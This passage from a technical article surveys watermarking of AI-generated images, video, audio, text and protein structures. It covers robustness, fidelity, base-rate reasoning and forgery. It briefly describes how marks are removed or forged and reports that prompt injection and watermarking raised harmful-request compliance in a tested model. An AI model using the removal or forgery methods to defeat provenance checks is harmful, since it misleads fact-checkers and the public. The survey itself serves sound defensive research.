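Stable Signature puts the mark into that last stage. Fernandez and colleagues first trained an encoder and a decoder in the usual post-hoc way, then discarded the encoder. They chose a 48-bit payload and retrained the generator's last stage until the decoder found that payload in every picture. A perceptual loss kept the pictures close to those of the original generator. The retraining used fewer than 500 pictures and took about a minute on one graphics processor. Because the payload is fixed in the generator's weights, a provider that wants to distinguish its customers must give each one a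 separately retrained copy.

Marking during generation takes no extra time per picture, and users of an open model cannot easily switch it off. Stable Diffusion's open-source release added its mark after generation, in a separate step of the code that anyone could disable.

Stable Signature is not lossless, however. Compared with the original generator's pictures, its pictures have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB, which is a difference of roughly 8 brightness levels per pixel. Fernandez and colleagues argue that this matters little because nobody sees the unmarked version, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) hardly changed in their tests. Moving the mark into the generator did not improve the robustness they measured. HiDDeN, used as an ordinary post-hoc mark, kept 98% of its bits after a combination of edits, compared with 92% for Stable Signature. It also reached 32 dB,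 though they saw more visible flaws in its pictures.

### A pattern in the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) marks a picture by changing the noise it is generated from, without altering the network. The method applies a Fourier transform to the noise, replaces the values for the coarsest patterns with a secret set of concentric rings, and converts the noise back. The picture is then generated as usual. The mark appears only as small differences in the layout of the scene, and there is no unmarked original to compare the picture with.

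The detector finds the mark by running generation backwards. It compresses the picture, uses the network to estimate how much noise each step removed, and adds that noise back until it reaches an estimate of the starting array. The estimate is imperfect, partly because the detector usually doesn't have the prompt. The detector flags the picture if the estimate is closer to the secret rings than would be likely by chance.

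Ordinary noise seldom contains such rings, so Tree-Ring somewhat affects the pictures. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the FID (lower is better) rose from 25.3 to 25.9. Tree-Ring also has no payload. A provider could try to give each customer a different ring pattern, but *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that the detector can distinguish only a small number of patterns.

### Noise that looks ordinary

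Gaussian Shading (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to leave the distribution of the starting noise unchanged. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion starts from 16,384 random numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The encoder repeats a 256-bit payload 64 times to fill 16,384 bits, then encrypts them with a secret key so that they look like coin flips. Each bit sets the sign of one number, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0, while the number's size stays random. Ordinary noise values are also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the marked noise has the usual distribution.

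The detector runs generation backwards, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. If it recovers only 60% of the signs correctly and the errors are independent, the vote is still correct for about 95% of payload bits.

Yang and colleagues call the method "performance-lossless" and define this precisely. Consider any efficient test, meaning a program that examines a picture and answers 1 or 0 in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the key. The mark is lossless if, for every such test,

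| Pr[test(marked picture) = 1] − Pr[test(ordinary picture) = 1] |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. The test could be a quality score or a trained classifier. If one of them could distinguish marked pictures, someone could use it to distinguish encrypted bits from real coin flips, by generating pictures from both. That would break the cipher, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

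A post-hoc mark cannot meet this standard without extra assumptions. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) point out in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that one can always distinguish a fixed picture from an altered copy of it.

### One picture or many

The proof for Gaussian Shading covers only a single picture, which can guarantee little. In an extreme example from Gunn and colleagues, a provider chooses its starting noise at random once and reuses it for every picture. Any one picture would have the right distribution, but the same prompt would always produce the same picture.

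Gaussian Shading has a milder form of this problem if the provider keeps the same key and payload. The sizes of the noise values vary from picture to picture, but all 16,384 signs stay the same. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts and measured their variety with LPIPS (higher is more varied). Unmarked pictures scored about 0.76 and Gaussian Shading pictures 0.65. When the prompt asked for a red rose breaking through ice, Gaussian Shading put the flower in the same place every time. *T2SMark* (2025) also shows Gaussian Shading pictures with very similar layouts, and adds fresh randomness to each picture to restore variety.

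Yang and colleagues found no loss in FID, which is supposed to reflect variety. Gunn and colleagues examined Yang's code and concluded that it appeared to use a new key for every picture.

A provider can do something similar in practice by keeping one key and adding a nonce, a number used only once, to the encryption of each picture. *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that this preserves quality and variety. But the provider can't tell which nonce belongs to a picture, so it has to store them all and try each one. With a billion nonces, the detector would have to decrypt the same signs a billion times per picture. It would also need about 191 matching bits out of 256, instead of 167, to keep the overall false positive rate at one in a million. The computation is a larger burden than the higher threshold, which the mark could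 usually meet, since Yang and colleagues read about 97% of its bits correctly after edits.

### Pseudorandom codes

Gunn and colleagues adopt a stricter standard from earlier work on marking text. Whoever runs the test may now request as many pictures as the test can handle, all marked with the same key, and choose each prompt after seeing the previous results. If no such test can detect the mark, then no efficiently computed measure of quality or variety can show a loss, because that measure would itself be a successful test.

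The method uses a pseudorandom code, a tool introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). The secret key contains a long list of small groups of positions in the noise, with three positions per group in most of the experiments. For each picture, the encoder draws a new random set of signs, constrained so that the signs in nearly every group multiply to a value fixed by the key. The signs look random to anyone without the list.

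The detector counts the groups that follow the rule. In an unmarked picture, about half follow it by chance. If the detector recovers 80% of the signs in a marked picture, about 60% of the groups follow the rule. With nearly 16,000 groups, a share that high would almost never occur by chance. The same code can carry a 512-bit payload.

The table shows the FID that Gunn and colleagues measured with a fixed key for each method:

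| Mark | FID, Stable Diffusion prompts | FID, COCO captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 76.4 |
| Pseudorandom code | 63.7 | 76.6 |
| Tree-Ring | 68.7 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian Shading | 69.9 | 77.9 |
| Stable Signature | 70.1 | 78.3 |

They also trained a separate classifier for each method on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. On new pictures, the classifier for the pseudorandom code did no better than guessing, while those for the other marks they tried were perfectly accurate.

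These results are good evidence that users would notice no loss, but they do not establish that the mark is strictly undetectable. Gunn and colleagues say that their settings do not guarantee this against a determined adversary, since someone with enough computing power could search for the groups of three. Groups of seven would be much harder to find, but they make the mark fragile. If the detector recovers 80% of the signs, only about 51% of the groups of seven follow the rule, which is barely above chance. Gunn and colleagues used groups of three in most of their tests because they wanted a robust mark, so robustness conflicts with the guarantee of no loss even here.

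### What survives the run backwards

The starting noise strongly influences the picture's layout, as in the rose example. Compression and added grain don't change that layout and only slightly disturb each estimated noise value, which matters little when the mark is spread over thousands of values. Cropping and rotation misalign the mark, as they do a post-hoc mark.

Wen and colleagues measured the chance that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is guessing. A version of Tree-Ring with random values instead of rings reached 99.9% after strong JPEG compression but 49% after a 75° rotation. The version with rings, which look the same when rotated, reached 94% after rotation.

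Changing the content can have the same effect as changing the position. Yang and colleagues flipped the signs of some noise values and regenerated the picture. They could read the payload reliably as long as they flipped fewer than 40% of the signs, and at high rates the picture itself changed significantly. This may also be why most of the noise-based marks that Lee and Cho tested survived AI editing, since many edits keep the layout.

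Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that running generation backwards has no built-in tolerance for rotation, scaling or shifting, and can amplify small changes to the pixels. Their bounds describe the worst case, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that marks usually fail. They also find that shifting the average of the noise away from zero makes a mark more robust. This finding is more serious for lossless marks, which cannot use such a shift because it would be detectable.

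Comparisons at matched false positive rates are incomplete. At a rate of one in a million, Yang and colleagues, who developed Gaussian Shading, detected 99.6% of its marks, 91% of Tree-Ring marks and 50% of Stable Signature marks after nine kinds of edit. The edits did not include rotations. *Gaussian Shannon* (2026) used the same rate and similar edits, and also detected about 90% of Tree-Ring marks. In Lee and Cho's 2026 benchmark, at a rate of about 1%, the pseudorandom code fell behind the best noise-based marks when ordinary distortions were applied after AI editing.

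None of these tests includes SynthID-O, which Google DeepMind compared only with other post-hoc systems. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) compares post-hoc marks with marks made during generation, for generators that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. The post-hoc marks did as well or better after changes to pixel values, but each one failed after either geometric edits or deliberate attacks.

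### Why Google chose a post-hoc mark

Gowal and colleagues wanted one encoder and one detector for all of Google's generators. A mark built into each generator would require a separate detector for each model and version, or one detector trained to recognise them all. With a post-hoc mark, the same detector works for every model, and the payload can identify which model made the picture. Engineers can also update the mark or turn it off without changing the generator.

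Another reason was the computation needed for detection. Running generation backwards takes many passes through a large network, typically 50, while a post-hoc detector needs only one. Yang and colleagues found that ten steps were enough for unedited pictures, but that is still a lot of computation for a platform that checks everything its users upload. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run detectors several orders of magnitude more often than encoders, so they would rather add an extra step when marking.

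Comparing a marked picture with its unmarked original can also show how much damage a post-hoc mark does. A loss of variety, however, is "incredibly difficult to test for", according to Gunn and colleagues. They argue that an undetectable mark makes such testing unnecessary. This argument is strong if a provider uses settings that the proof covers, but the proof does not cover the robust settings that Gunn and colleagues use.

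Supporters of in-generation marks also argue that users of open models can disable a separate marking step. This supports Stable Signature, whose mark is in the model's weights, but not Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading or pseudorandom codes, which mark the starting noise, because whoever runs an open model chooses that noise.

Some newer methods avoid the computationally heavy backward run. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an existing post-hoc detector to steer the generator towards pictures the detector will recognise. Detection then takes a single pass, but generation takes longer.

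Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, watermark pictures without access to the generator's internals. They request several pictures for the same prompt, use a secret key to score the content of each, and return one that the scores favour. The selected picture has exactly the generator's usual distribution when averaged over all possible keys. This guarantee is weaker than undetectability because it does not cover many pictures made with one key, although variety hardly fell when they tested a fixed key. The method also worked with OpenAI's closed image generator.

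However, a single picture provides little evidence. If the provider chooses among *N* ordinary pictures, the chance that any of them triggers the detector is at most *N* times the false positive rate. With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can therefore find at most 3.2% of marked pictures. Yossef and colleagues get much better results by combining the scores of ten pictures from the same source. That could help a platform examine an account that posts many pictures, but it would not have helped a fact-checker who had only the McConnell picture.

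## How does the trade-off change outside still images?

Whether a watermark lasts depends on how much detail the marked item has that its users won't miss, and on how much of that detail survives ordinary processing. Video, sound, text and designed molecules differ widely on both counts. A video supplies 24 or more pictures every second, which might make it easier to mark, since Yossef and colleagues got much stronger evidence by combining ten pictures from one source.

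### Video

Video watermarking methods usually write the same payload into every frame and combine what they decode from each. *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) decodes each frame separately, averages the outputs for each bit, and rounds the average to 0 or 1. If errors in different frames were independent, combining three seconds of video (72 frames) would correct them about as well as Gaussian Shading's majority vote among 64 copies of each bit.

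Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and compression damages them in similar ways, so averaging them helps less when reading a watermark. Codecs such as H.264 store an occasional frame in full and describe the frames between by how things move, plus small corrections. This saves space by removing repetition, but it can also remove part of a faint mark repeated in every frame. Platforms apply these codecs automatically when people upload or download a video. Even with three seconds of frames to average, the first version of Video Seal read only 85% of bits correctly in compressed videos, against 99% in compressed photographs. Fernandez and colleagues also tried giving more weight to frames in which the decoder was confident, but after combined edits this raised the share of correct bits only from 73.0% to 74.2%.

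Fidelity in video includes motion as well as the look of each frame. A mark that is invisible in a paused frame may shimmer when the video plays, because it changes slightly from one frame to the next. PSNR and SSIM do not capture this because they compare each frame only with its own unmarked original. Fernandez and colleagues found that TrustMark's pattern followed moving objects and looked like a shadow, while Video Seal's blobs stayed in place. They warn that no clear measure of such flaws exists.

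Part of the flicker comes from attempts to save computation. Running the encoder on every frame is slow, and there are several ways to avoid it:

- The encoder can mark one frame in four and leave the rest alone. Any visible trace then blinks on and off, compression easily removes the mark, and the decoder wastes effort on unmarked frames.
- Video Seal computes a residual for one frame in four and copies it onto the next three. If something moves in the meantime, the residual no longer fits the picture and leaves a ghost.
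- Pixel Seal averages the encoder's internal description of what is in the scene over four frames, but its last layers still compute a separate residual for each frame.

Souček and colleagues used Pixel Seal's method to watermark videos 1.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy. A more aggressive version was 2.2 times as fast but lowered bit accuracy after combined edits from 68% to 66%. They say quality did not suffer, but they support this with PSNR, which would not show flicker.

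They compared four systems on the first three seconds of 96 real videos. "Combined edits" means H.264 compression, a crop and a change of brightness:

| System | Payload (bits) | Bit accuracy, compression | Bit accuracy, geometric edits | Bit accuracy, combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 32 | 82% | 60% | 56% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 81% | 83% | 64% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 87% | 87% | 59% |
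| Pixel Seal | 256 | 86% | 98% | 68% |

Souček and colleagues write that Pixel Seal outperforms all the others on video, which is clearly true after geometric edits. After compression alone, Video Seal 1.0 is slightly ahead, both here and on a set of AI-generated videos. By the error-correction formula used above for Chunky Seal, Pixel Seal's 86% bit accuracy corresponds to about 106 usable bits in a compressed video, compared with about 235 in a compressed photograph.

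The 68% bit accuracy after combined edits probably varies widely between clips. If every clip had 68% of its bits right, a match that good would occur by chance about once in 100 million tries. Souček and colleagues report a much smaller probability, about one in 10²⁴ when averaged on a logarithmic scale. Both figures would fit if a third of the edited clips kept nearly all their bits and the rest had only about half right, as expected from random guessing. In that case, how heavily the platform compresses the video may matter more than any choice the watermark's designer makes.

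An average can also overstate how many videos a detector would find. For one combination of edits, Fernandez and colleagues report an average chance-match probability of 10^−6.1 and conclude that a detector would find most of the edited videos at a false positive rate of one in a million. An average that barely passes the threshold does not establish this, because a few very clear detections could produce it even if most clips fail.

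Training on video is also difficult. Frames from one clip are so alike that a batch of them offers little variety. When Fernandez and colleagues trained a model only on videos, its bit accuracy stayed very low. They got the best results by training on photographs first and adding compressed videos later. Souček and colleagues did not train Pixel Seal on video at all, yet it still did better after combined edits.

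### Sound

A marked recording has high fidelity if listeners hear no hiss, clicks or change of voice. Designers of sound watermarks can use masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. MP3 and similar formats discard the sounds that masking hides, and *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) gives this as the reason that compression can remove hand-designed marks. Learned marks survive compression in the older formats better. WavMark, an early learned system, misread at most 2.43% of its bits after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second.

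People often cut and splice recordings. Someone might insert three seconds of cloned speech into an hour-long interview, and a detector that averages over the whole hour would miss it because it makes up less than 0.1% of the file. AudioSeal, which Robin San Roman and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, was built for this case. Its detector gives a separate probability for every sample, at 16,000 samples per second. Training removes the mark from random stretches and penalises the detector for flagging them, so the detector learns both whether a mark is present and where it begins and ends. It can also read a 16-bit payload by averaging over the marked samples. Cropping does little harm, because detection doesn't depend on where a fragment sat in the original.

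The harder problem is the neural audio codec, which compresses sound into a description and generates new sound from it. In EnCodec, one network turns a short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces the list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, replaces the remaining difference with the nearest entry in a second codebook, and so on. It stores only the entry numbers, which another network uses to generate the new sound. A listener hears the same words in much the same voice, but any detail that the codebooks don't cover is lost, as when a model redraws a picture. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that speech synthesis and audio language models also use these codes internally, so a recording can go through a codec without anyone meaning to compress it.

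*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested its own system, DeltaMark, against AudioSeal and WavMark. The table shows the share of marked recordings that each system detected. DAC and TiCodec are neural codecs, and DAC keeps more detail at q9 than at q7:

| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
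| AAC, 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DAC, q9 | 99.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| DAC, q8 | 98.7% | 76.7% | 0% |
| DAC, q7 | 96.5% | 55.2% | 0% |
| TiCodec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |

WavMark survives MP3 and AAC almost perfectly but does not survive the neural codec DAC, so tests on the older formats are a poor guide to robustness against neural codecs. The comparison somewhat favours DeltaMark, which flagged between 0.2% and 1% of unmarked recordings, while the other two flagged none. A looser threshold for AudioSeal might have narrowed the gap. Neither DeltaMark nor AudioSeal was trained on DAC, though AudioSeal was trained on EnCodec, so robustness to one neural codec can carry over to a similar one. It did not carry over to TiCodec, which represents speech with fewer codes and leaves less room for other information.

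Several newer systems therefore put the mark in the description that the codec keeps. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) writes it into the codes of the speech codec SpeechTokenizer and reports substantially better survival. This changes what fidelity is measured against. A recording marked in this way has been through the codec, so it may be almost identical to an unmarked recording that the codec has rebuilt and still differ audibly from the original. The rebuilt version is a fair baseline for synthetic speech that a model makes from such codes anyway, but not for a journalist's interview. *CRAW* (2026) adapts an existing system, TimbreWatermark, to withstand neural codecs. Three such papers appeared between July and September 2026, which suggests that the problem is still open.

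### Text

An encoder can brighten a pixel by one level in 255, but in text it has to replace whole words, all of which the reader sees. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, calls text "a very compressed medium" in which people would notice almost any change, but a reader without the original would have no reason to question "overcast" where the writer might have put "grey". Such choices are limited, though. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two words would do, it can hold at most 20 bits, and a message that long would leave no room for error correction.

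Researchers have nevertheless trained encoders and decoders for text. In the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer, which Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz published in 2021, one network hides a payload in a passage by making a few small word substitutions. A second network recovers the payload, and a discriminator learns to distinguish rewritten text from ordinary text. Picking a word blocks the gradient, as rounding does in JPEG, so during training the encoder outputs a weighted blend of possible words, which can change gradually. It chooses single words only when in use. The system hid four bits in 80 words. REMARK-LLM, a later system for text written by language models, also trains with blends of words and is designed for longer payloads. Both systems rewrite finished text, so every hidden bit risks introducing a slightly wrong word, and names, numbers and negations can't be swapped at all.

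Companies now watermark text as the model generates it, rather than altering it afterwards. A language model picks each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) at random from a list of likely candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine that random choice, and that anyone with the key can later check whether the choices fit. This requires no trained encoder and is the counterpart of hiding a mark in a picture's starting noise. The method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, has few choices to use in short passages, and in proofreading, code or statements of fact, where often only one word is right. Anthropic's mark also carries no information about the user, so it can provide evidence that Claude was probably involved but cannot identify a customer.

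Normal processing for text means editing, paraphrasing and translation. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to remove it. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can greatly weaken detection. This is the textual equivalent of AI redrawing, but it does more damage because the mark consists of the words themselves, and the only coarser layer that could hold it is the meaning.

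### When the text is an instruction

Anthropic says that its watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's answers. It cites its own tests and a Google DeepMind trial in which users of the Gemini chatbot rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Those tests covered prose, but language models also work as agents, acting through other software by writing tool calls. These are short structured commands that might search a database or send an email. Fidelity here means that the agent still does the right thing, and changing one word in a tool call can send an email to a different recipient.

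Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, a report that Andrea Siposova published on 17 September 2026, tested how the SynthID-Text watermark affects language models' performance. Her team ran each model on every task twice, once with the mark and once without, keeping the input, random seed and task order the same. They used the "non-distortionary" setting, which is supposed to leave the probability of each word unchanged on average. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that the tests covered three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and that six of seven models did worse on a standard test of tool calls with the mark on. (Lasso Security's own summary counts six models, not seven.) According to Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, the marked and unmarked versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 differed in 16.8% of their tool-call decisions.

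Blanco also writes that Google's Gemma-3-27b gave conflicting answers with and without a watermark in 6.0% of pairs, and that this share rose to 23.5% under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads. Compliance with harmful requests rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

The disagreements alone do not show harm. A mark that replaces one source of randomness with another will change many individual answers, as would a new random seed. Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI agents, says that on some models the mark changed behaviour more than a change of temperature did. That comparison is useful, but a second unmarked run with a different seed would be a more direct one. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because random changes should help about as often as they hurt. But even if the mark made no difference on average, there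 would be about a 6% chance of six or more of the seven models doing worse.

The effect still has a plausible mechanism. Like the guarantee for Yossef and colleagues' pictures, the non-distortionary guarantee holds only on average over possible keys. With any one key, a particular context always gets the same pseudo-random choice, so an unlucky choice can recur. Lasso Security found that the effect varied with the key as well as the model. Anthropic would presumably reply that when an output must be exact, the watermark has no choices to influence. That is true of a tool's name and the punctuation around it, but less true of a search query or a file path, where a model may give several values similar probabilities even though only one is right.

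The seven models that Blanco lists are all open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and don't include Claude or Gemini. A stronger model may be unsure less often about which argument to give a tool. The report is a good reason to test an agent with its watermark switched on, but weak evidence of how often a leading model would make mistakes. A provider could also leave tool calls unmarked, since hardly anyone needs to trace them as text.

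### Designed proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Generative models can now generate new shapes as lists of atomic coordinates. Fidelity here means that the marked protein must still fold as intended and do its job, regardless of how it looks.

*FoldMark* (2024) hides payloads of 4 to 32 bits in the structures that such models produce. Its basic measure of damage is the root-mean-square deviation, a typical distance between matching atoms once the software has laid one structure over the other:

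RMSD = √[ (1/*N*) · Σ |*r_i* − *s_i*|² ]

Here *r_i* and *s_i* are the positions of atom *i* in the two structures, and *N* is the number of atoms compared. A stricter test for newly invented proteins is self-consistency. One program proposes an amino-acid sequence that should fold into the marked shape, another predicts how that sequence would fold, and the RMSD between the two shapes shows whether the design is believable.

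In most tests with fewer than 16 bits, FoldMark recovered nearly all the bits with very little effect on these scores. Results got worse as payloads grew, as they do with images. Payloads this short are also too unreliable for searching a large public database, because an unmarked structure has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching a given 15-bit payload. The scores are also only calculated, and a small RMSD does not guarantee that a protein works, because an enzyme may depend on a few atoms whose displacement hardly affects the average.

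A mark in the coordinates probably does not survive outside the file. To make the protein, a laboratory orders DNA that encodes the amino-acid sequence, and cells make the chain, which then folds. Small shifts that an encoder made to the coordinates therefore reach the real molecule only if they changed the sequence, or if the sequence happens to reproduce them when it folds. Designers commonly accept a predicted fold within about 2 ångströms of the design (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so folding could easily introduce differences larger than a subtle mark. Reading the mark back would also require measuring the protein's structure in the laboratory, which introduces further errors.

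A mark in a protein's sequence would be much sturdier than one in its structure, because anyone holding the protein or its DNA could read the sequence exactly, and every copy would carry the same one. But sequences, like text, are hard to mark because they are made of discrete units. There are only 20 standard amino acids, and a wrong substitution can ruin the molecule. FoldMark's recovery rates are for digital structures, so its marks could help a company show that a file came from its model, but the rates don't show that anyone could trace a physical sample.

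### Where there is room to hide bits

The uncompressed size of an artefact gives a rough upper limit on its spare detail. The sizes below are simple calculations, and the payloads are those of the systems described above:

| Artefact | Uncompressed size (bits) | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| One second of high-definition video | 1.2 billion | 256 (Pixel Seal, repeated in every frame) |
| One second of speech at 16,000 samples | 256,000 | 16 (AudioSeal) |
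| 200 words of English | about 10,000 | about 10 (Adversarial Watermarking Transformer) |
| Sequence of a 200-amino-acid protein | about 860 | under 16 for reliable reading (FoldMark, in the coordinates instead) |

Video has over 100,000 times as much raw data as the paragraph of text, but its payload is only about 25 times as long. Designers use most of the extra room for repetition because codecs discard most of the data. MP3 at 32 kilobits per second keeps only an eighth of the speech data in the table, and neural codecs can work with a few thousand bits a second. As codecs get better at keeping only what people notice, they leave less room for an imperceptible mark. Text and protein sequences have little such room even before compression, so a mark there has to use choices that affect the meaning or the molecule.

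## What does a detected or missing mark prove?

A detected watermark shows only that software from a participating company probably produced or changed at least part of the file. The FAQ on Google's SynthID checking site, which opened to everyone on 6 October 2026, gives much the same interpretation, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company.

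### What a detected mark leaves open

A mark does not show that the content is false. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a photograph of a real press event, shared by the Scottish politician John Swinney, in which the writing on the signs was garbled. His party said it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured a billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". The party did not say whether it had used AI. If it had used a tool that adds a watermark, a detector could have correctly found a mark in a picture of a real event.

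Neither Google's watermark nor OpenAI's shows whether an image was wholly generated or only modified, according to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*. The mark also doesn't identify who posted the picture or wrote the caption. Even a payload that identifies a customer would lead only to the account that generated the file, and anyone could have reposted it since.

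Fact-checkers therefore combine the mark with other evidence. For example, people shared a picture of a huge crowd as the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture contained a SynthID mark and had been online since at least February. The date alone disproves the caption, as it would for an ordinary photograph, and the mark indicates that the crowd may never have existed.

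### How many positive results are correct?

Suppose that a detector finds 99.7% of marked files and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. These are roughly SynthID-O's rates in Google's own tests. Out of 100,000 files, 1% carry a mark. The detector finds 997 of those 1,000 files, and it also flags 99 of the 99,000 unmarked ones. Of its 1,096 positive results, 91% are correct. In general, if a share *p* of the files is marked, the share of positive results that are correct is

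*p* · TPR / [ *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR ]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The answer depends heavily on *p*:

| Share of files that are marked | Correct positives, FPR 0.1% | Correct positives, FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 97% |

A fact-checker would be near the bottom of this table. AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). Not all of it carries a mark, but if half did, more than 99% of positive results would be correct at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The five disputed pictures that Full Fact investigated in October came from politicians. But a newspaper that ran every picture from politicians' press offices through the same detector would probably be nearer the top of the table, where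 a positive result may be no more likely to be right than wrong.

The last column matters because nobody outside Google knows which column applies. The checking site publishes no accuracy rates, and SynthID-O is a different version that Google tested mostly on ordinary photographs. A tenfold rise in the false positive rate weakens a detected mark as evidence about as much as a tenfold drop in the share of marked files. Rijo reports that, according to Google, people make a million verification requests a day. If 90% of those files had no mark, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 900 false alarms a day.

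The calculation covers only the detector's own errors, but software can also misreport a correct result. Schenk (2026) reports in *Warning* that Gemini did this when it mixed up separate checks in one chat, producing both false positives and false negatives. Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and his own tests supported this.

### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

A file with no detectable mark may be an ordinary photograph, or it may come from a generator that adds no mark or adds one the detector cannot read. It may also have had a mark that was later lost. In July, Gemini recognised only marks from Google's own tools, so a negative result from Gemini could not show whether OpenAI had made the picture. AI redrawing can remove a mark, and so can much simpler changes. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that SynthID's detector missed a photograph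 of a screen showing a Google AI image.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many AI-made files carry a readable mark. Suppose that a quarter of the pictures on a fact-checker's desk are AI-made, and that the detector has the same error rates as before. The table shows how likely a picture is to be AI-made after the detector finds nothing:

| Share of AI-made pictures with a readable mark | Chance that the picture is AI-made after a negative result |
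|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% |

If half of AI-made pictures are marked, a negative result only about halves the odds that a picture is AI-made. A positive result raises the odds that a file is marked nearly a thousandfold (a detection rate of 0.997 divided by a false-positive rate of 0.001).

Deliberate fakes are probably less likely to carry a mark than AI-made pictures in general, because someone who plans to deceive people has a reason to choose a generator that doesn't add one. A negative result is therefore less informative about deliberate fakes, which are the pictures fact-checkers worry about most.

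### Forged marks

The base-rate calculation also counts only accidental false positives. Forgers cause them on purpose, to blame a company for a picture it never made or to discredit a real photograph as AI-generated. If forgers put a working mark on one in every thousand unmarked files, the effective false positive rate doubles to 0.2%. With 1% of files marked, the share of positives that are correct falls from 91% to 83%. This average understates the problem for pictures people care about, because forgers would target those.

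Robustness can help forgers. A robust decoder has to accept many altered versions of each marked picture, including cropped, recoloured and partly covered ones. Accepting more changes makes the mark harder to remove, but it also makes the decoder more likely to accept pictures that the mark's owner never made. In the simplest case, someone pastes a weapon into a marked street scene, and the decoder still reads the genuine mark even though the owner's generator never drew the weapon.

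Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. An attacker removes a mark by pushing the detection score below the threshold and forges one by pushing it above, so lowering the threshold makes removal harder but forgery easier. In principle, a decoder could still tolerate compression while rejecting a change of subject, but most decoders lack the necessary means of checking what the picture shows.

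Marks that don't depend on the picture's content are especially easy to forge. The hand-made spread-spectrum mark adds the same pattern to every picture with a given payload, so anyone who isolated the pattern could add it to another picture. Learned marks vary more from picture to picture, but they can also be forged. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Elsahar, Lacatusu and colleagues, 2025) reports forging several post-hoc marks, each from a single marked picture and without knowledge of the watermarking system.

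Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject and Report* that a forger can transfer even a strictly undetectable mark to other content without detecting it, so hiding the mark better does not prevent forgery.

### Defences against forgery

A secret key stops outsiders from creating a valid mark from scratch, but it protects less against copying an existing one, just as someone can photocopy a signature they can't imitate. Restricting access to the detector makes it harder to forge or remove a mark by trial and error. Google's checking site, for example, has daily limits, and its terms ban bulk checking by software.

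A stronger defence is to tie each mark to the picture that carries it. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID with extra losses that make a mark taken from one picture less likely to work on another. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a mark that depends on the picture's content and that a verifier can check cryptographically, so malicious changes to the picture become visible.

Wang and colleagues' system, Tripwire-WM, shows in more detail how such a tie can work. It builds on marks such as the pseudorandom code, which use only the signs of the starting noise values. Tripwire-WM uses the sizes of those values to store a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows. Because the final picture does not exist yet, the generator first makes a draft from noise with the same signs. A network summarises the draft, and the generator makes the final picture from noise that contains the summary.

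To write each bit, the encoder either keeps a noise value's size *a* or replaces it with

Flip(*a*) = *F*⁻¹(1 − *F*(*a*))

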